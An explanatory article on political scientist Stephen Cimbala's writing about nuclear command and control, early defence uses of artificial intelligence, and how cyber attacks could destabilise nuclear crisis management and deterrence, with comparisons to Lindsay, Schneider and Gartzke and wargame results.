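# Stephen Cimbala on artificial intelligence, cyberwar and nuclear deterrence

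## Who Stephen Cimbala is and what nuclear deterrence depends on

Stephen J. Cimbala (born 1943) is an American political scientist who has written on nuclear strategy since the early 1980s. In his later work he argues that attacks on computers and networks may be useful in a conventional war, but could wreck the communication and judgement that two nuclear powers need to end a crisis without fighting. The argument grew out of Cold War concerns about who would give the orders in a nuclear war and whether anyone would receive them.

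Cimbala received his doctorate from the University of Wisconsin in 1969 and has consulted for US government agencies and defence contractors, according to Penn State Brandywine's profile, *Stephen Cimbala*. He joined Pennsylvania State University in 1973, after four years at Stony Brook, and became a distinguished professor there in 2000. The reference entry *Cimbala, Stephen J* lists seventeen books he had written by 2000, and eight of the books he wrote or edited are dated 1987. The books cover NATO, Soviet forces, intelligence, missile defence and how wars end.

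Cimbala often writes with others. Penn State credits him and Adam Lowther with *Defending the Arsenal* (2017), an edited book on why modernising America's nuclear forces still matters, and a 2023 chapter on nuclear danger in Asia. He also often writes with Lawrence Korb, an assistant secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan.

### Surviving forces and working command

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if the attacker believes the victim could still retaliate after the attack. Strategists therefore distinguish a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces, from a second strike, the retaliation by whatever forces survive.

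Nuclear deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive a surprise attack. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and an enemy could destroy 900 of them by surprise. If the remaining 100 could still reach the enemy's cities, the attack would ruin the attacker too, so a sensible enemy would not try it. If all 1,000 warheads were kept at two airfields, one salvo could destroy them, and they would deter much less. This is why the nuclear powers have spent so much on submarines and hardened silos.

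Deterrence requires more than weapons that can survive an attack. Someone has to notice the attack, someone with the authority has to decide on a response, and the order has to reach the crews. The people, procedures, sensors and communications that make this possible are called nuclear command and control. An enemy who cannot find the submarines might still prevent retaliation by killing the few people who can order them to fire, or by cutting the links between those people and the submarines. Strategists call this decapitation.

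A command system can fail in two opposite ways. In a missed attack, leaders don't detect the incoming warheads or don't believe the warning. In a false alarm, sensors or analysts report an attack that isn't happening. Making leaders quicker to believe a warning lowers the risk of a missed attack but raises the risk that a false alarm will start a war. A hypothetical warning system that catches 99 in 100 real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand would produce about eleven alarms over thirty years of peace, all of them false. An officer on duty would be right to doubt each one, but the same habit of doubt would be catastrophic in a real attack.

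Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis sees an advantage in striking first. Two rivals that keep their missiles on submarines at sea have it, because neither can find the other's submarines and so neither gains by striking first. If both move their missiles to a few known bases, each has a reason to strike before the other does.

Launch on warning is a policy of firing when sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed. A president who hears that missiles will hit the country's silos in twelve minutes could fire the missiles in those silos first, so the incoming warheads would hit empty silos. If the warning was false, the president would have started a nuclear war.

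Predelegation is authority given in advance to commanders to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. For example, a government might authorize a general in an airborne command post to order retaliation if the capital is destroyed and the general cannot reach any lawful successor. This makes decapitation less attractive to an enemy. It also allows more people to make the decision, and a general in an aircraft may struggle to tell whether the government has been destroyed or a communications link has failed.

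### What Cimbala wrote about command in 1983 and 1984

Cimbala came to these questions through a debate over what nuclear forces are for. Under "assured destruction", the doctrine associated with Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in the 1960s, the United States would deter the Soviet Union by threatening to destroy its society. From 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger added limited nuclear options, and by 1980 the Carter administration had a "countervailing strategy" that implied selective strikes over a long war. In "War-Fighting Deterrence", a 1983 article in the US Air Force's professional journal, *Air University Review*, Cimbala criticized these administrations for announcing a way of fighting without acquiring the means to do it.

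He named four requirements for such a strategy to be credible. The United States would need command systems that could survive attack; targets that matched its political aims; some ability to limit damage at home through missile, air and civil defence; and a plan for ending the war. Cimbala listed command first and called it the "brain" of the retaliatory forces. He also found the gap between announced policy and actual equipment most apparent in command. He wrote that command systems able to survive even the Soviet threat of the late 1970s would not be available until the latter part of the 1980s.

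Cimbala admits that these requirements conflict. A strategist might want to target Soviet leaders, on the theory that they valued their own rule above everything else, but killing them could leave no one to negotiate an end to the war. Cimbala also judged better command technology both stabilising and destabilising. He expected satellite navigation, combined with sensors able to locate any nuclear explosion on earth, to let American commanders see what had happened and choose new targets during a war. But he also expected that the Soviet Union would try to copy the technology and would build weapons to destroy the satellites.

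Theorists who accepted mutual vulnerability thought all such planning futile. Some argued that a nuclear war would cut communications between Washington and Moscow, so that no one could agree on terms. Cimbala replied that a government unwilling to define victory and defeat in advance has no strategy. This is a fair argument for planning, but it does not show that the plan could be carried out, and his own account of the command system's weakness considerably strengthens the objection. He also thought that the better the United States met the four requirements, the more its European allies would suspect it of planning a nuclear war confined to Europe. He addressed that problem in a separate article in the September–October 1984 issue of *Air University Review*.

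Colonel Thomas Volkmann's article directly followed Cimbala's in the 1983 issue of Air University's journal. Volkmann argued that American dependence on computers had become a weakness that an enemy could exploit anonymously. He envisaged saboteurs blowing up thousands of computer centres at once and proposed, among other measures, replacing the big centres with networks of small machines. This made sense as a defence against bombs, but attackers later used networks to break into computers remotely.

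Cimbala examined the "brain" on its own in "U.S. Strategic C3I: A Conceptual Framework" (*Air University Review*, November–December 1984). C3I stands for command, control, communications and intelligence. He argued that command is primarily a matter of thinking and only secondarily of hardware or organisation charts. He divided this thinking into five functions: analysis (deciding what one needs to know, who should know it and when), optimization (choosing the best mix of means), intelligence-gathering, feedback (learning what one's decisions have done) and synthesis (joining the other four).

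Cimbala's main example of analysis is attack warning. Satellites would give at most thirty minutes' notice of a Soviet attack with land-based missiles. The first signal would be too ambiguous to justify more than putting forces on alert and perhaps moving the president and other leaders out of Washington. Cimbala wrote that the United States did not intend to launch its land-based missiles on warning, so the president would wait for better information from the ground before choosing a response. By then the president would have fewer options and less time, and if missiles from Soviet submarines had struck the command system first, there might be no one left to order a response. But acting too soon would risk retaliating against an attack that never happened or misjudging a real one. Cimbala wrote that more war plans give the president "a larger menu but not necessarily a better one" unless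 the command system can survive and identify the kind of attack under way.

Cimbala also discusses feedback during the war itself. If force commanders could not identify who held lawful authority, or could not reach them, officers on submarines and aircraft would take over the responsibilities of political leaders by default. This differs from predelegation because nobody has decided on it in advance. Even then, the officers could do little without knowing which forces had survived. Moving leaders into the air would not solve the problem. The president's emergency aircraft was based in Indiana and would have to meet him somewhere under extreme pressure, and every airborne command post would eventually run out of flying time or places to land. Cimbala considered feedback about the enemy the most important. Leaders would need to know whether the Soviets meant to continue or stop, and whether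 Washington could send Soviet leaders a message they would accept as credible and authoritative.

In his section on intelligence, Cimbala also wrote that in peacetime American agencies were good at counting Soviet warheads and measuring their accuracy, but mostly guessed at Soviet intentions. Planners had worried for years that a Soviet strike could destroy America's land-based missiles, and several administrations had looked for safer ways to base them. Cimbala thought this search was largely in vain. The ability to launch such a strike did not show that Soviet leaders would choose to, and their doctrine and record in past crises suggested that they would not. He warned that a wrong guess in a crisis could start a war that neither side intended.

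The 1984 article also qualifies the one from 1983, in which Cimbala wanted the means to fight a limited nuclear war and then stop it. He now distinguished "survivable" command, which can still send launch orders after an attack, from "enduring" command, which can go on directing a war through repeated exchanges. Enduring command was expensive, and he feared it would give leaders false confidence that they could control a long nuclear war.

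The dangers in Cimbala's 1984 article are incoming warheads, the side effects of nuclear explosions in the atmosphere or in space, and the death of leaders, not computer intrusions. But much of the harm that worried him is harm to information. A president might be unable to tell what a warning means, an officer might not know whether there is still a government, and rivals might be unable to send each other a believable message. An intruder in the right networks could in principle cause any of these failures without firing a shot, and could do it during a crisis, before either side had decided to fight. Cimbala later made that connection when he considered how cyber attacks could affect four requirements of crisis management. The 1984 article contains the reasoning behind this later work but very little evidence. It has no case studies or measurements, and Cimbala called it a rough outline.

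### What artificial intelligence meant to defence planners in 1987

Thirty minutes is very little time to interpret an ambiguous warning, and in the 1980s some planners hoped computers could help. John Mallery, a political scientist at MIT, wrote more generally in *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988) that sound decisions require officials to consider more information than they have time for.

The artificial intelligence available at the time was mostly expert systems. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as rules of the form "if these things are true, conclude this", which the computer then applied to new cases. One such system, which Douglas Lenat and two colleagues presented in 1983 and which Mallery includes in his bibliography, dealt with "indications and warning", the work of spotting signs of a coming attack. The method suits fields with many experienced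 practitioners and many past cases. Nobody had ever managed a war between two nuclear-armed sides, so the rules for one would have had to come from people's guesses.

Planners also wanted AI for "battle management", above all in the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence programme that followed Reagan's March 1983 speech. A defence against a large attack would have to track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether it had hit, all within the missiles' flight time, which people could not do unaided. In the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies*, a task force under the biologist Joshua Lederberg listed battle management and the simulation of warfare among the most valuable military uses of advanced computing. Lieutenant General Melvin Chubb, who commanded the Air Force's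 electronics division, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I*, that SDI pushed battle management, including artificial intelligence, as far as it would go. At the same time, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding a Strategic Computing Program to apply AI to weapons, which the critic Jon Jacky describes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*.

Some computer scientists did not believe the "Star Wars" effort would work. David Parnas, who had served on the official panel on computing for battle management, explained in *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (1985) why he thought it would not meet its stated goals. One difficulty was that nobody could test the software against a real Soviet attack before it was needed to stop one.

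Cimbala edited *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Lexington Books, 1987) in the middle of this argument, the same year as a separate volume on SDI. Mallery cites seven of its chapters, whose titles show how broad the subject was then. Stephen Andriole wrote on AI and its limits in strategic intelligence analysis. Paul Davis, who was also working with RAND colleagues on models of how national leaders decide in war games, presented a technique for studying deterrence, escalation and the ending of wars. Other contributors modelled decisions to go to war, looked for patterns in foreign policy, simulated possible futures for the Middle East and examined political limits in energy. These authors mostly used computers to study decisions, a much more modest aim than having computers make them.

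Cimbala's own chapter, "Artificial Intelligence and SDI: Corollaries or Compatriots?", took up the harder case of missile defence, where a machine might have to act before any person could review what it was doing. His title leaves open whether AI and SDI had to go together. Another 1987 book, *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, which Allan Din edited for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also covered the subject, with chapters on software for strategic defence and on simulating nuclear strategy, the second also by Davis.

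Mallery reviewed the computer models of foreign policy that existed by 1988 and found none ready to use in practical decisions. He thought they could teach scholars a good deal about how governments reason, but he advised against applying AI to critical areas of national defence.

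## How cyber attacks could upset the management of a nuclear crisis

By the end of the 1990s, Cimbala had turned from studying incoming warheads to studying intrusions into computer networks. In *Nuclear Crisis Management and "Cyberwar"*, an article for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Cimbala (2011) argued that blinding an enemy, as the United States largely did to Iraq in 1991, may be self-defeating in a nuclear crisis, because each side needs the other to see and think clearly.

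Cimbala describes a crisis as combining high threat, little time to decide and confusion about what is happening. In crisis management, rivals try to protect their interests without going to war, so they compete and cooperate at the same time. Drawing on the political scientist Alexander George and others, he says this requires clear communication, relief from time pressure, a face-saving way out, and an accurate view of the other side's intentions and forces. He thinks cyberwar, a term he uses almost interchangeably with "information warfare", could undermine all four.

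### Clear communication

Rivals in a crisis have to tell each other how they see the situation, and enough of those messages have to arrive intact, even if the rivals want different things. Cimbala imagines two states, A and B, one of which has planted a virus in the other's communications network. The virus activates during the crisis and destroys or alters data. A sends a message meant to show resolve, but B takes it to mean that A will yield. A may believe that B has understood the message and see no need to repeat it. B therefore presses on and meets resistance it did not expect, which makes the confrontation much more dangerous.

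If B planted the virus, perhaps to make it harder for A to organize an attack, then B has misled itself. This is the core of Cimbala's case against cyberwar in a nuclear crisis. But a single message is rarely the only evidence. Cimbala (2018), in *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence*, a later version of the article, noted that states also signal by assembling forces, and B could presumably see A's troops moving up. B would stay mistaken only if the virus also corrupted its intelligence or if B wanted to believe that A was giving in.

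Leaders also need clear communication with their own forces. Suppose they have predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons, and a cyber attack then clogs or cuts their links to the commanders who hold it. A commander who cannot reach the capital may conclude that the situation is desperate enough to meet the conditions for firing. The leaders know that it isn't, but they do not know what the commander believes and cannot correct the mistake. Cimbala gives the example of American missile submarines in the Cold War. If they had come under attack and lost contact with Washington, their officers might have decided jointly to launch because nobody had told them not to.

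### Time and a way out

Leaders under time pressure may escalate mainly because they think they have run out of time. Cimbala's example is July 1914, when leaders in Berlin, St Petersburg and Vienna came to believe that only prompt mobilization and attack could save them from decisive losses. Their mobilization timetables then made it hard for anyone to slow down. Haste also makes missed attacks and false alarms more likely, because warning staff get used to an opponent's routine and may misread anything unusual.

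Cimbala expects cyber attacks to shorten the time leaders have in a nuclear crisis, or at least to make them feel that it is running out. A government that finds false data in its command system may panic at the thought of losing its military options. If it decided to fight, it might do so incompetently. The American nuclear war plan during the Cold War depended on exact timing and careful damage estimates. Cimbala thought corrupted networks would have led to repeated strikes on the same targets, and quite possibly strikes on friendly ones.

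The need for a way out is clearest in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy publicly promised not to attack Cuba and privately agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from allied territory, which let the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdraw his own missiles without humiliation. Kennedy's circle took some days to see that humiliating Khrushchev would make him less willing to settle, and some advisers argued for an air strike and invasion throughout the thirteen days. Cimbala, following historians of the crisis, suggests that Kennedy might have chosen to attack if he had had less time or had not run the discussion in a way that brought out alternatives.

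A cyber attack could reduce the options to what Cimbala calls "the few and desperate". Officials whose networks are full of junk will ask poor questions, get stock answers, and be inclined to accept the first adequate plan. Launch on warning makes this worse because it leaves almost no time to check a first impression. The Cuban case also suggests that the four requirements depend on one another. Kennedy needed time to find a way out, and he needed a fair picture of Khrushchev's position to know that it was worth offering. An attack on any one requirement could therefore damage the rest.

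### An accurate view of the other side

Intentions and capabilities can change during a crisis, and the signs are often ambiguous. A government that raises its alert level wants to show that it is ready for war but does not intend to start one. Its own agencies may undermine this message. George pointed out that a crisis activates many complex standing orders, and that leaders seldom know all of them. They may not realize, for instance, that a higher alert gives forces in the field more freedom to shoot.

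At the tensest point of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and both sides sent up fighters. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that Soviet air defences might have mistaken the plane for a bomber or a scout ahead of an attack. Cimbala suspects that the flight went ahead because of bureaucratic inertia and because policymakers had not seen how dangerous a routine mission had become. He uses the incident to show the danger of false impressions, which cyberwar could make more common.

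However, nobody had tampered with anyone's network. The incident shows that crises produce dangerous confusion even without hacking, which supports Cimbala's view that there is little margin for error. It also shows that a confused government can choose caution, as Moscow did when it gave the Americans the benefit of the doubt and let their fighters escort the plane home.

### Breaking into a network one also needs

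Cimbala thinks military needs will make it hard for governments to agree not to use cyber attacks in a nuclear crisis, despite the danger. Each side wants to know whether and when the other will use nuclear weapons first, and to obstruct it if possible. To do this, it has to get into the other's networks and perhaps leave "logic bombs", programs that do damage when triggered. But each side also needs to tell the other, reliably, that it would rather step back and will do so if the other does. An attack on the opponent's networks may destroy the means of delivering that message or any reason to believe it, and Cimbala offers no solution to this problem.

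*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection of essays, points out that spying on an opponent's networks may improve understanding of its intentions, which is one of Cimbala's four requirements for managing a crisis. But spying can cause trouble if the opponent discovers it. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the political scientist Jon Lindsay explains that an intruder who only wants to look uses the same methods as one preparing to destroy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, started as reconnaissance. A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command system during a crisis cannot easily tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to sabotage, and may assume sabotage.

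### What changed between 1999 and 2022

The four steps are older than the 2011 article. *Nuclear Crisis Management and Information Warfare* (Cimbala, 1999), published in the Army War College's journal *Parameters*, gives the same requirements and Cuban examples in nearly the same words. But in 1999 Cimbala first had to persuade readers that nuclear weapons still mattered after the Cold War, and his main worry was a poor Russia with ageing warning systems and weak conventional forces. He asked, "What do we think the Russians will do when their bunkers go bonkers?" and quoted V. I. Tsymbal, who told a Moscow conference in 1995 that Russia kept the right to answer information warfare with nuclear weapons.

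Some of his judgements later shifted. In 1999 he wrote that nuclear weapons affected crisis decisions less dramatically than people sometimes supposed, but by 2011 he said only that the effect was hard to measure. He also became warier of attacking an enemy's command system. In 1999 he called crippling it "at best a necessary" condition of success in a nuclear crisis, while in 2011 he thought it might conflict with keeping the fighting under control.

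The 2011 version added the dilemma about penetrating networks, and two recent cases. In 2008, Russia combined cyber attacks with land and air operations against Georgia without making explicit nuclear threats. Stuxnet came to light in 2010, and one expert thought it had set back Iran's nuclear programme by two years. Cimbala asked what would have happened if Iran had already had nuclear weapons, had been in a crisis with Israel, and had not known who was responsible. He suggested that third parties might even use such attacks to start a war between two rivals.

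In 2018 Cimbala replaced the Stuxnet passage and the dilemma with a discussion of "left-of-launch" attacks, which disable missiles before or during launch. The United States had apparently used such attacks against North Korea. Cimbala asked whether a country attacked this way in a crisis would back down, or fire because it feared losing the ability to retaliate.

Reviewers of a draft found it odd that leaders would start a cyberwar in a crisis they wanted to end, rather than save it for a first strike. Cimbala conceded the logic but replied that leaders could use a cyber attack to bargain, either to get better terms or to make an enemy doubt its own missiles. This gives leaders a motive but slightly weakens his case. Leaders who are bargaining have good reason to leave alone the channels they bargain through, so the damage Cimbala fears would have to come mostly from accident or miscalculation.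 He allows for that, noting that malware planted earlier might activate unexpectedly.

In a chapter of his 2020 book, Cimbala also warned that a foreign power could leave malware in nuclear command or launch systems and activate it on demand. He suggested that governments might have to link nuclear and cyber stability explicitly in doctrine, which would require nuclear commanders and cyber specialists to work together.

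*Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* (Cimbala, 2022), the longest version, returns to the dilemma and adds an argument about the size of arsenals. In his view, the one virtue of the huge Cold War arsenals was that they had so much redundancy that fairly simple warning and command systems were good enough. Smaller arsenals leave less to spare if a cyber attack accompanies a physical one, and a government with few weapons may be more tempted to strike early. He also proposed that the American and Russian cyber commands have their own hotline.

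The 2022 article describes two more near misses. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, while Soviet leaders feared that the West was preparing a first strike. In January 1995 a Norwegian-American research rocket, launched to study the northern lights, set off Russia's warning system, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. Neither incident involved a cyber attack. In more than twenty years of revision, Cimbala added examples of cyber attacks and nuclear scares, but his case still rests on analogy because he did not find a nuclear crisis in which one side was known to have attacked the other's command network.

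### Whether attackers could reach nuclear command

Lindsay doubts that many attackers could compromise a nuclear command system. They would need long reconnaissance, expert knowledge of the particular system, rehearsals, some idea of how its operators would react, and a way to monitor and redirect the intrusion once it began. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and it targeted only the production of nuclear fuel. Lindsay expects the command system of a working arsenal to be even harder to attack. He also thinks that anyone who tried would want other forces to fall back on if the operation failed, so the likely attackers are other nuclear powers.

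This counts against Cimbala's idea that outsiders could start a war between two rivals, but not against a crisis between the United States and Russia, the pair he worries about most. Lindsay adds that a plot by outsiders needs a gullible and impulsive target, and that the victim might well work out who was responsible because there are so few capable attackers.

Cimbala and Lindsay disagree about weaker nuclear states. In 2011 Cimbala accepted that the United States might benefit from using cyberwar early on against an opponent with a small nuclear arsenal or none. Lindsay considers the most dangerous pairing to be a state with a small arsenal and poor cyber defences facing a strong nuclear power with good cyber weapons, and gives North Korea and the United States as his example. Cimbala's 2022 point about small arsenals fits Lindsay's view better than it fits his own earlier one.

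The effect of a cyber attack also depends on how a country builds its networks. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) argues in her essay *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that knocking out a few sensors would achieve little, because modern warning systems have so many. The few centres that issue orders matter far more, but they are the hardest to get into. She worries most about attackers who leave the system running and change its data. Even small changes might lead operators to distrust everything on their screens. This resembles Cimbala's altered signal more than his severed link, which suggests that the altered signal deserves more attention.

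Cimbala quotes the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair, who wrote in 1993 that there was no accepted way to calculate how a command system would perform in war, and no way to test an estimate. As a result, it is hard to prove that such a system is vulnerable, and a government in a crisis cannot fully reassure itself that its own system would work.

### Whether confusion leads to war or to caution

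Most of Cimbala's argument assumes that confused leaders become more dangerous. In the 2018 and 2022 versions he quotes the RAND analyst Martin Libicki, who gives more specific conditions. Libicki thinks crisis management has time to work when there is little pressure to respond quickly, a temporary loss is tolerable, and there is reason to give the other side some benefit of the doubt. When delay weakens a state's position, the loss is intolerable, and there is no doubt about who did what, leaders may decide to force a resolution.

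By this standard, the same cyber attack could affect two countries quite differently. A country with submarines safely at sea can tolerate losing a communications link for an hour, but one that relies on launch on warning may not be able to. Libicki's last condition also counts against Cimbala's argument, since uncertainty about who attacked, or why, can be a reason to wait.

Lindsay makes a similar objection. He lists twenty-one ways cyber operations might lead to nuclear escalation and judges only four plausible without many further assumptions. Most involve error or muddled thinking, and he cites an earlier book by Cimbala as typical of work on that kind of risk. Lindsay argues that a leader who finds the command system failing has learned that the country is in a weaker position than it seemed, and might sensibly back down. He worries more about attacks that stay secret, because the victim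 then bargains as though its weapons still work while the attacker knows they don't.

In 2022 Cimbala recommended that leaders keep wargaming such scenarios, though he warned that other states might take the games for preparation. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) describes a series already under way at the time, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed border region. In a second, more severe scenario, the neighbour invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces.

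The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group learned that it had a cyber weapon with a high probability of cutting off the enemy's ability to launch nuclear attacks. Another learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them. A third learned both things, and the fourth learned neither. The researchers made the weapon more powerful than a real one was likely to be, so that if it made no difference, a weaker one probably wouldn't either.

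| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and in the second only teams with their own cyber weapon did. Fear of the enemy's cyber weapon did not push teams into striking first. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some explained that they weren't sure their nuclear weapons would work. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own cyber weapon is the greater danger. The numbers are small, though, since 21 percent is around six teams if the groups were about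 equal in size.

These results are some evidence against Cimbala's prediction of panic, but they do not refute it. The players read about the vulnerability on a handout rather than watching their own command system fail. They also had no live opponent to exchange messages with, so the game could not test whether an altered signal would mislead anyone.

The game does strengthen his case about commanders who lose contact with their leaders. Cimbala assumed that leaders had already given those commanders authority to fire. In the game, many vulnerable teams chose to delegate that authority because of the cyber threat, or to automate the launch. One team planned to have lower-level commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system.

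Cimbala wrote in 2022 that states' experience of managing nuclear crises came "almost entirely prior to the information age". Real crises now offer a little more evidence. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, using cyber weapons as well as conventional ones, and President Vladimir Putin put Russian nuclear forces on a special alert. By that autumn the Biden administration was seriously worried that Russia would use a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. The United States has since acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its operations against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* finds that the use of such technologies in war has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. But Ukraine, Iran and Venezuela have no nuclear weapons, so none of these cases shows how a nuclear power would react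 if a rival attacked its command network during a crisis.

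## Whether cyberwar and nuclear deterrence can coexist

Nuclear deterrence has to work in peacetime as well as in crises, and governments constantly break into each other's networks in peacetime. Few specialists study both nuclear deterrence and cyberwar, a split that Cimbala calls "cyber-nuclear separatism" in *Nuclear Deterrence in Cyber-ia*, a 2016 article for *Air & Space Power Journal*. He accepts the split as a division of labour but thinks it is misleading, because nuclear forces depend on computers for warning, information and orders. An enemy could attack the same missile with a warhead or through the network that controls it. But he also argues that nuclear deterrence theory does not fit cyberwar, so planners have to consider the two together without treating one as a version of the other.

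### Why deterrence theory transfers badly

Cimbala compares cyberwar with nuclear deterrence in a table, most of which he had already published in *Nuclear Deterrence and Cyber* (2014). The comparison is slightly lopsided because it sets a way of fighting against a way of preventing a fight. But each contrast shows something that a nuclear threat has and a cyber threat usually lacks.

A threat to retaliate works only if the victim can tell whom to retaliate against. Investigators would almost certainly identify a state that launched a nuclear attack, and might trace even a terrorist's nuclear material to its source. A cyber attacker, however, can pose as someone else. Cimbala lists six well-known attacks from 2007 to 2013, including those on Estonia, the oil company Saudi Aramco and American banks, and gives only a "suspected perpetrator" for each. All six suspects are governments, so victims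 sometimes have some idea who attacked them, but it is harder to become sure enough in time to act.

That problem became more serious in 2018, when the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, allowed nuclear retaliation against a devastating non-nuclear attack. Cimbala (2018), in *The Trump Nuclear Posture Review*, took this to include cyber attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. He noted that the policy assumes the government can identify the attacker, which he called "no small challenge".

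Nuclear and cyber weapons also differ in the damage they do. Even a "limited" nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and everyone knows it. Cyber attacks mostly disrupt and confuse, although Stuxnet did destroy machinery. *Chasing Its Tail* (Cimbala, 2012) quotes Libicki's remark that in the Cold War the thousandth bomb could be as powerful as the first. A cyber weapon relies on a flaw the defender has not found, and may stop working once the defender finds it. The harm also depends on how long the victim takes to recover, which neither side knows beforehand. This makes it hard to threaten an enemy with steadily mounting punishment.

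Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with unbearable retaliation, while deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the attack will fail. Nuclear powers rely mainly on punishment because they cannot expect to stop every warhead. Denial is more promising in cyberspace, where good defences and quick repairs can defeat an attack. A government that copied nuclear strategy for cyberspace would therefore put too much effort into threats and too little into fixing its networks.

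Deterrence also needs a threshold that both sides can recognize. The first hostile use of a nuclear weapon since 1945 would transform world politics whatever the size of the explosion, and nobody would doubt that deterrence had failed. A cyber intrusion can go unnoticed for a long time, and some victims who notice one never report it. A government that threatened to punish every serious intrusion would therefore not know how often its threat had failed.

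Finally, almost anyone can take part in cyberwar, while a nuclear force that can survive a first strike requires a state, a large scientific establishment and decades of spending. Nuclear deterrence therefore involves a few governments with cities to lose, whereas hackers may own nothing worth threatening. However, being able to take part in cyberwar does not give someone access to a nuclear command system. Lindsay writes that the difficulty of gaining covert control of such a system "cannot be overstated".

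Cimbala cites the computer-security scholar Dorothy Denning, who found that most comparisons of nuclear and cyber deterrence end in the conclusion that nuclear principles "fall apart in cyberspace". She suggests trying to deter particular cyber weapons, or extending existing international and criminal law to cover some cyber activities. Her example of such a weapon is a nuclear device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Since that device is itself a nuclear weapon, the example suggests that little of nuclear deterrence theory carries over to cyberwar.

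### Whether the two compete or reinforce each other

Cimbala (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Information Age*, treats the meeting of nuclear weapons and cyberwar as unplanned. The book covers cyberwar in crises, North Korea, nuclear first use in Europe, abolition, New START (the 2010 US-Russian arms treaty) and missile defence. According to Diskaya (2013), in *Book Review*, its thesis is that nuclear weapons have outlived predictions of their obsolescence and now appeal to states that fear attack or blackmail. Major Dennis Crawford, who taught at the US Air Force Academy, praised the book's balanced approach to arms control and its scepticism about a world without nuclear weapons.

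In 2011, Cimbala accepted that early cyber attacks might help the United States against a weak opponent, and suggested that nuclear deterrence and cyberwar could then act as "joint multipliers". The United States would not have to mention its nuclear arsenal because the opponent would already know about it. Russia fought Georgia in roughly this way in 2008. But Cimbala adds that if Georgia had belonged to NATO, Russia's nuclear weapons would have become a much more visible threat. An attack on a weak country can therefore become a confrontation between nuclear powers if that country has strong allies.

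*Chasing Its Tail* contains a bolder proposal for combining the two. If the United States and Russia each cut their forces to about 1,000 long-range warheads, neither would have enough for the long target lists of the Cold War. Cimbala thought that firing at the enemy's remaining missiles would be futile and that destroying cities would be inhumane, though he would keep the threat to do so in reserve. He suggested aiming retaliation at power supplies, transport, refineries and command networks instead, using cyber and conventional weapons alongside nuclear ones. The aim would be to paralyse the enemy rather than kill its population.

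Cimbala himself raised three objections to the proposal. A state that feared for its own networks might strike first, the threat might not deter a determined attacker, and nobody knows how to end such a war, especially if it destroys the links needed for negotiation. He answered the second objection by saying that leaders have feared damage far short of total destruction. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, called ten nuclear weapons on ten cities a "disaster beyond history". But Cimbala also conceded in a note that even small nuclear attacks on infrastructure would do unprecedented damage. The proposal would change the weapons' targets more than their effects on people living nearby.

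Cimbala sees mostly danger in cyberwar between nuclear equals. In *Nuclear deterrence and cyber warfare*, Cimbala (2017) thought future nuclear war plans might begin with a wave of cyber strikes, or with a longer effort to plant malware and map weaknesses. Even a successful attack could leave the attacker worse off. In the 2012 article, he warned that neither side could limit or stop a war against an opponent that was "brain dead as well as partly but not completely disarmed".

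### Weapons to show and weapons to hide

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and Lindsay explain the danger differently. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), they start from the fact that nuclear powers can reveal their weapons without making them much less effective. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases, because an enemy that knew about a missile still could not count on stopping it. This openness helped both sides agree on how bad a war would be, and rivals who agree on that have good reason to settle.

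To convince a victim that a cyberattack would work, the attacker would have to reveal enough for the victim to block it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the "cyber commitment problem". Defenders patched the flaws that Stuxnet used, for example, within weeks of its discovery. Cyber weapons are therefore better for using than for threatening, while the opposite is true of nuclear weapons.

This is why Lindsay worries about attacks that stay secret. If one country has secretly disabled its rival's launch network, neither sees a reason to back down, and the attacker can't reveal the attack without giving the rival a chance to repair the network. Both governments can reason well from what they know and still end up at war.

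Cimbala's best-known scenario needs a victim who notices something. In the 2012 book he imagined a government that discovers "a sudden burst of holes" in its warning system and strikes first. Gartzke and Lindsay think this could happen too, and they work out how the result depends on what the victim knows:

| What the victim knows | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and there has been no attack | Deterrence holds |
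| Nothing, but its command system no longer works | War, because the two sides misjudge each other |
| It has found an attack and cannot repair the damage | It gives way, or fires before it loses more |
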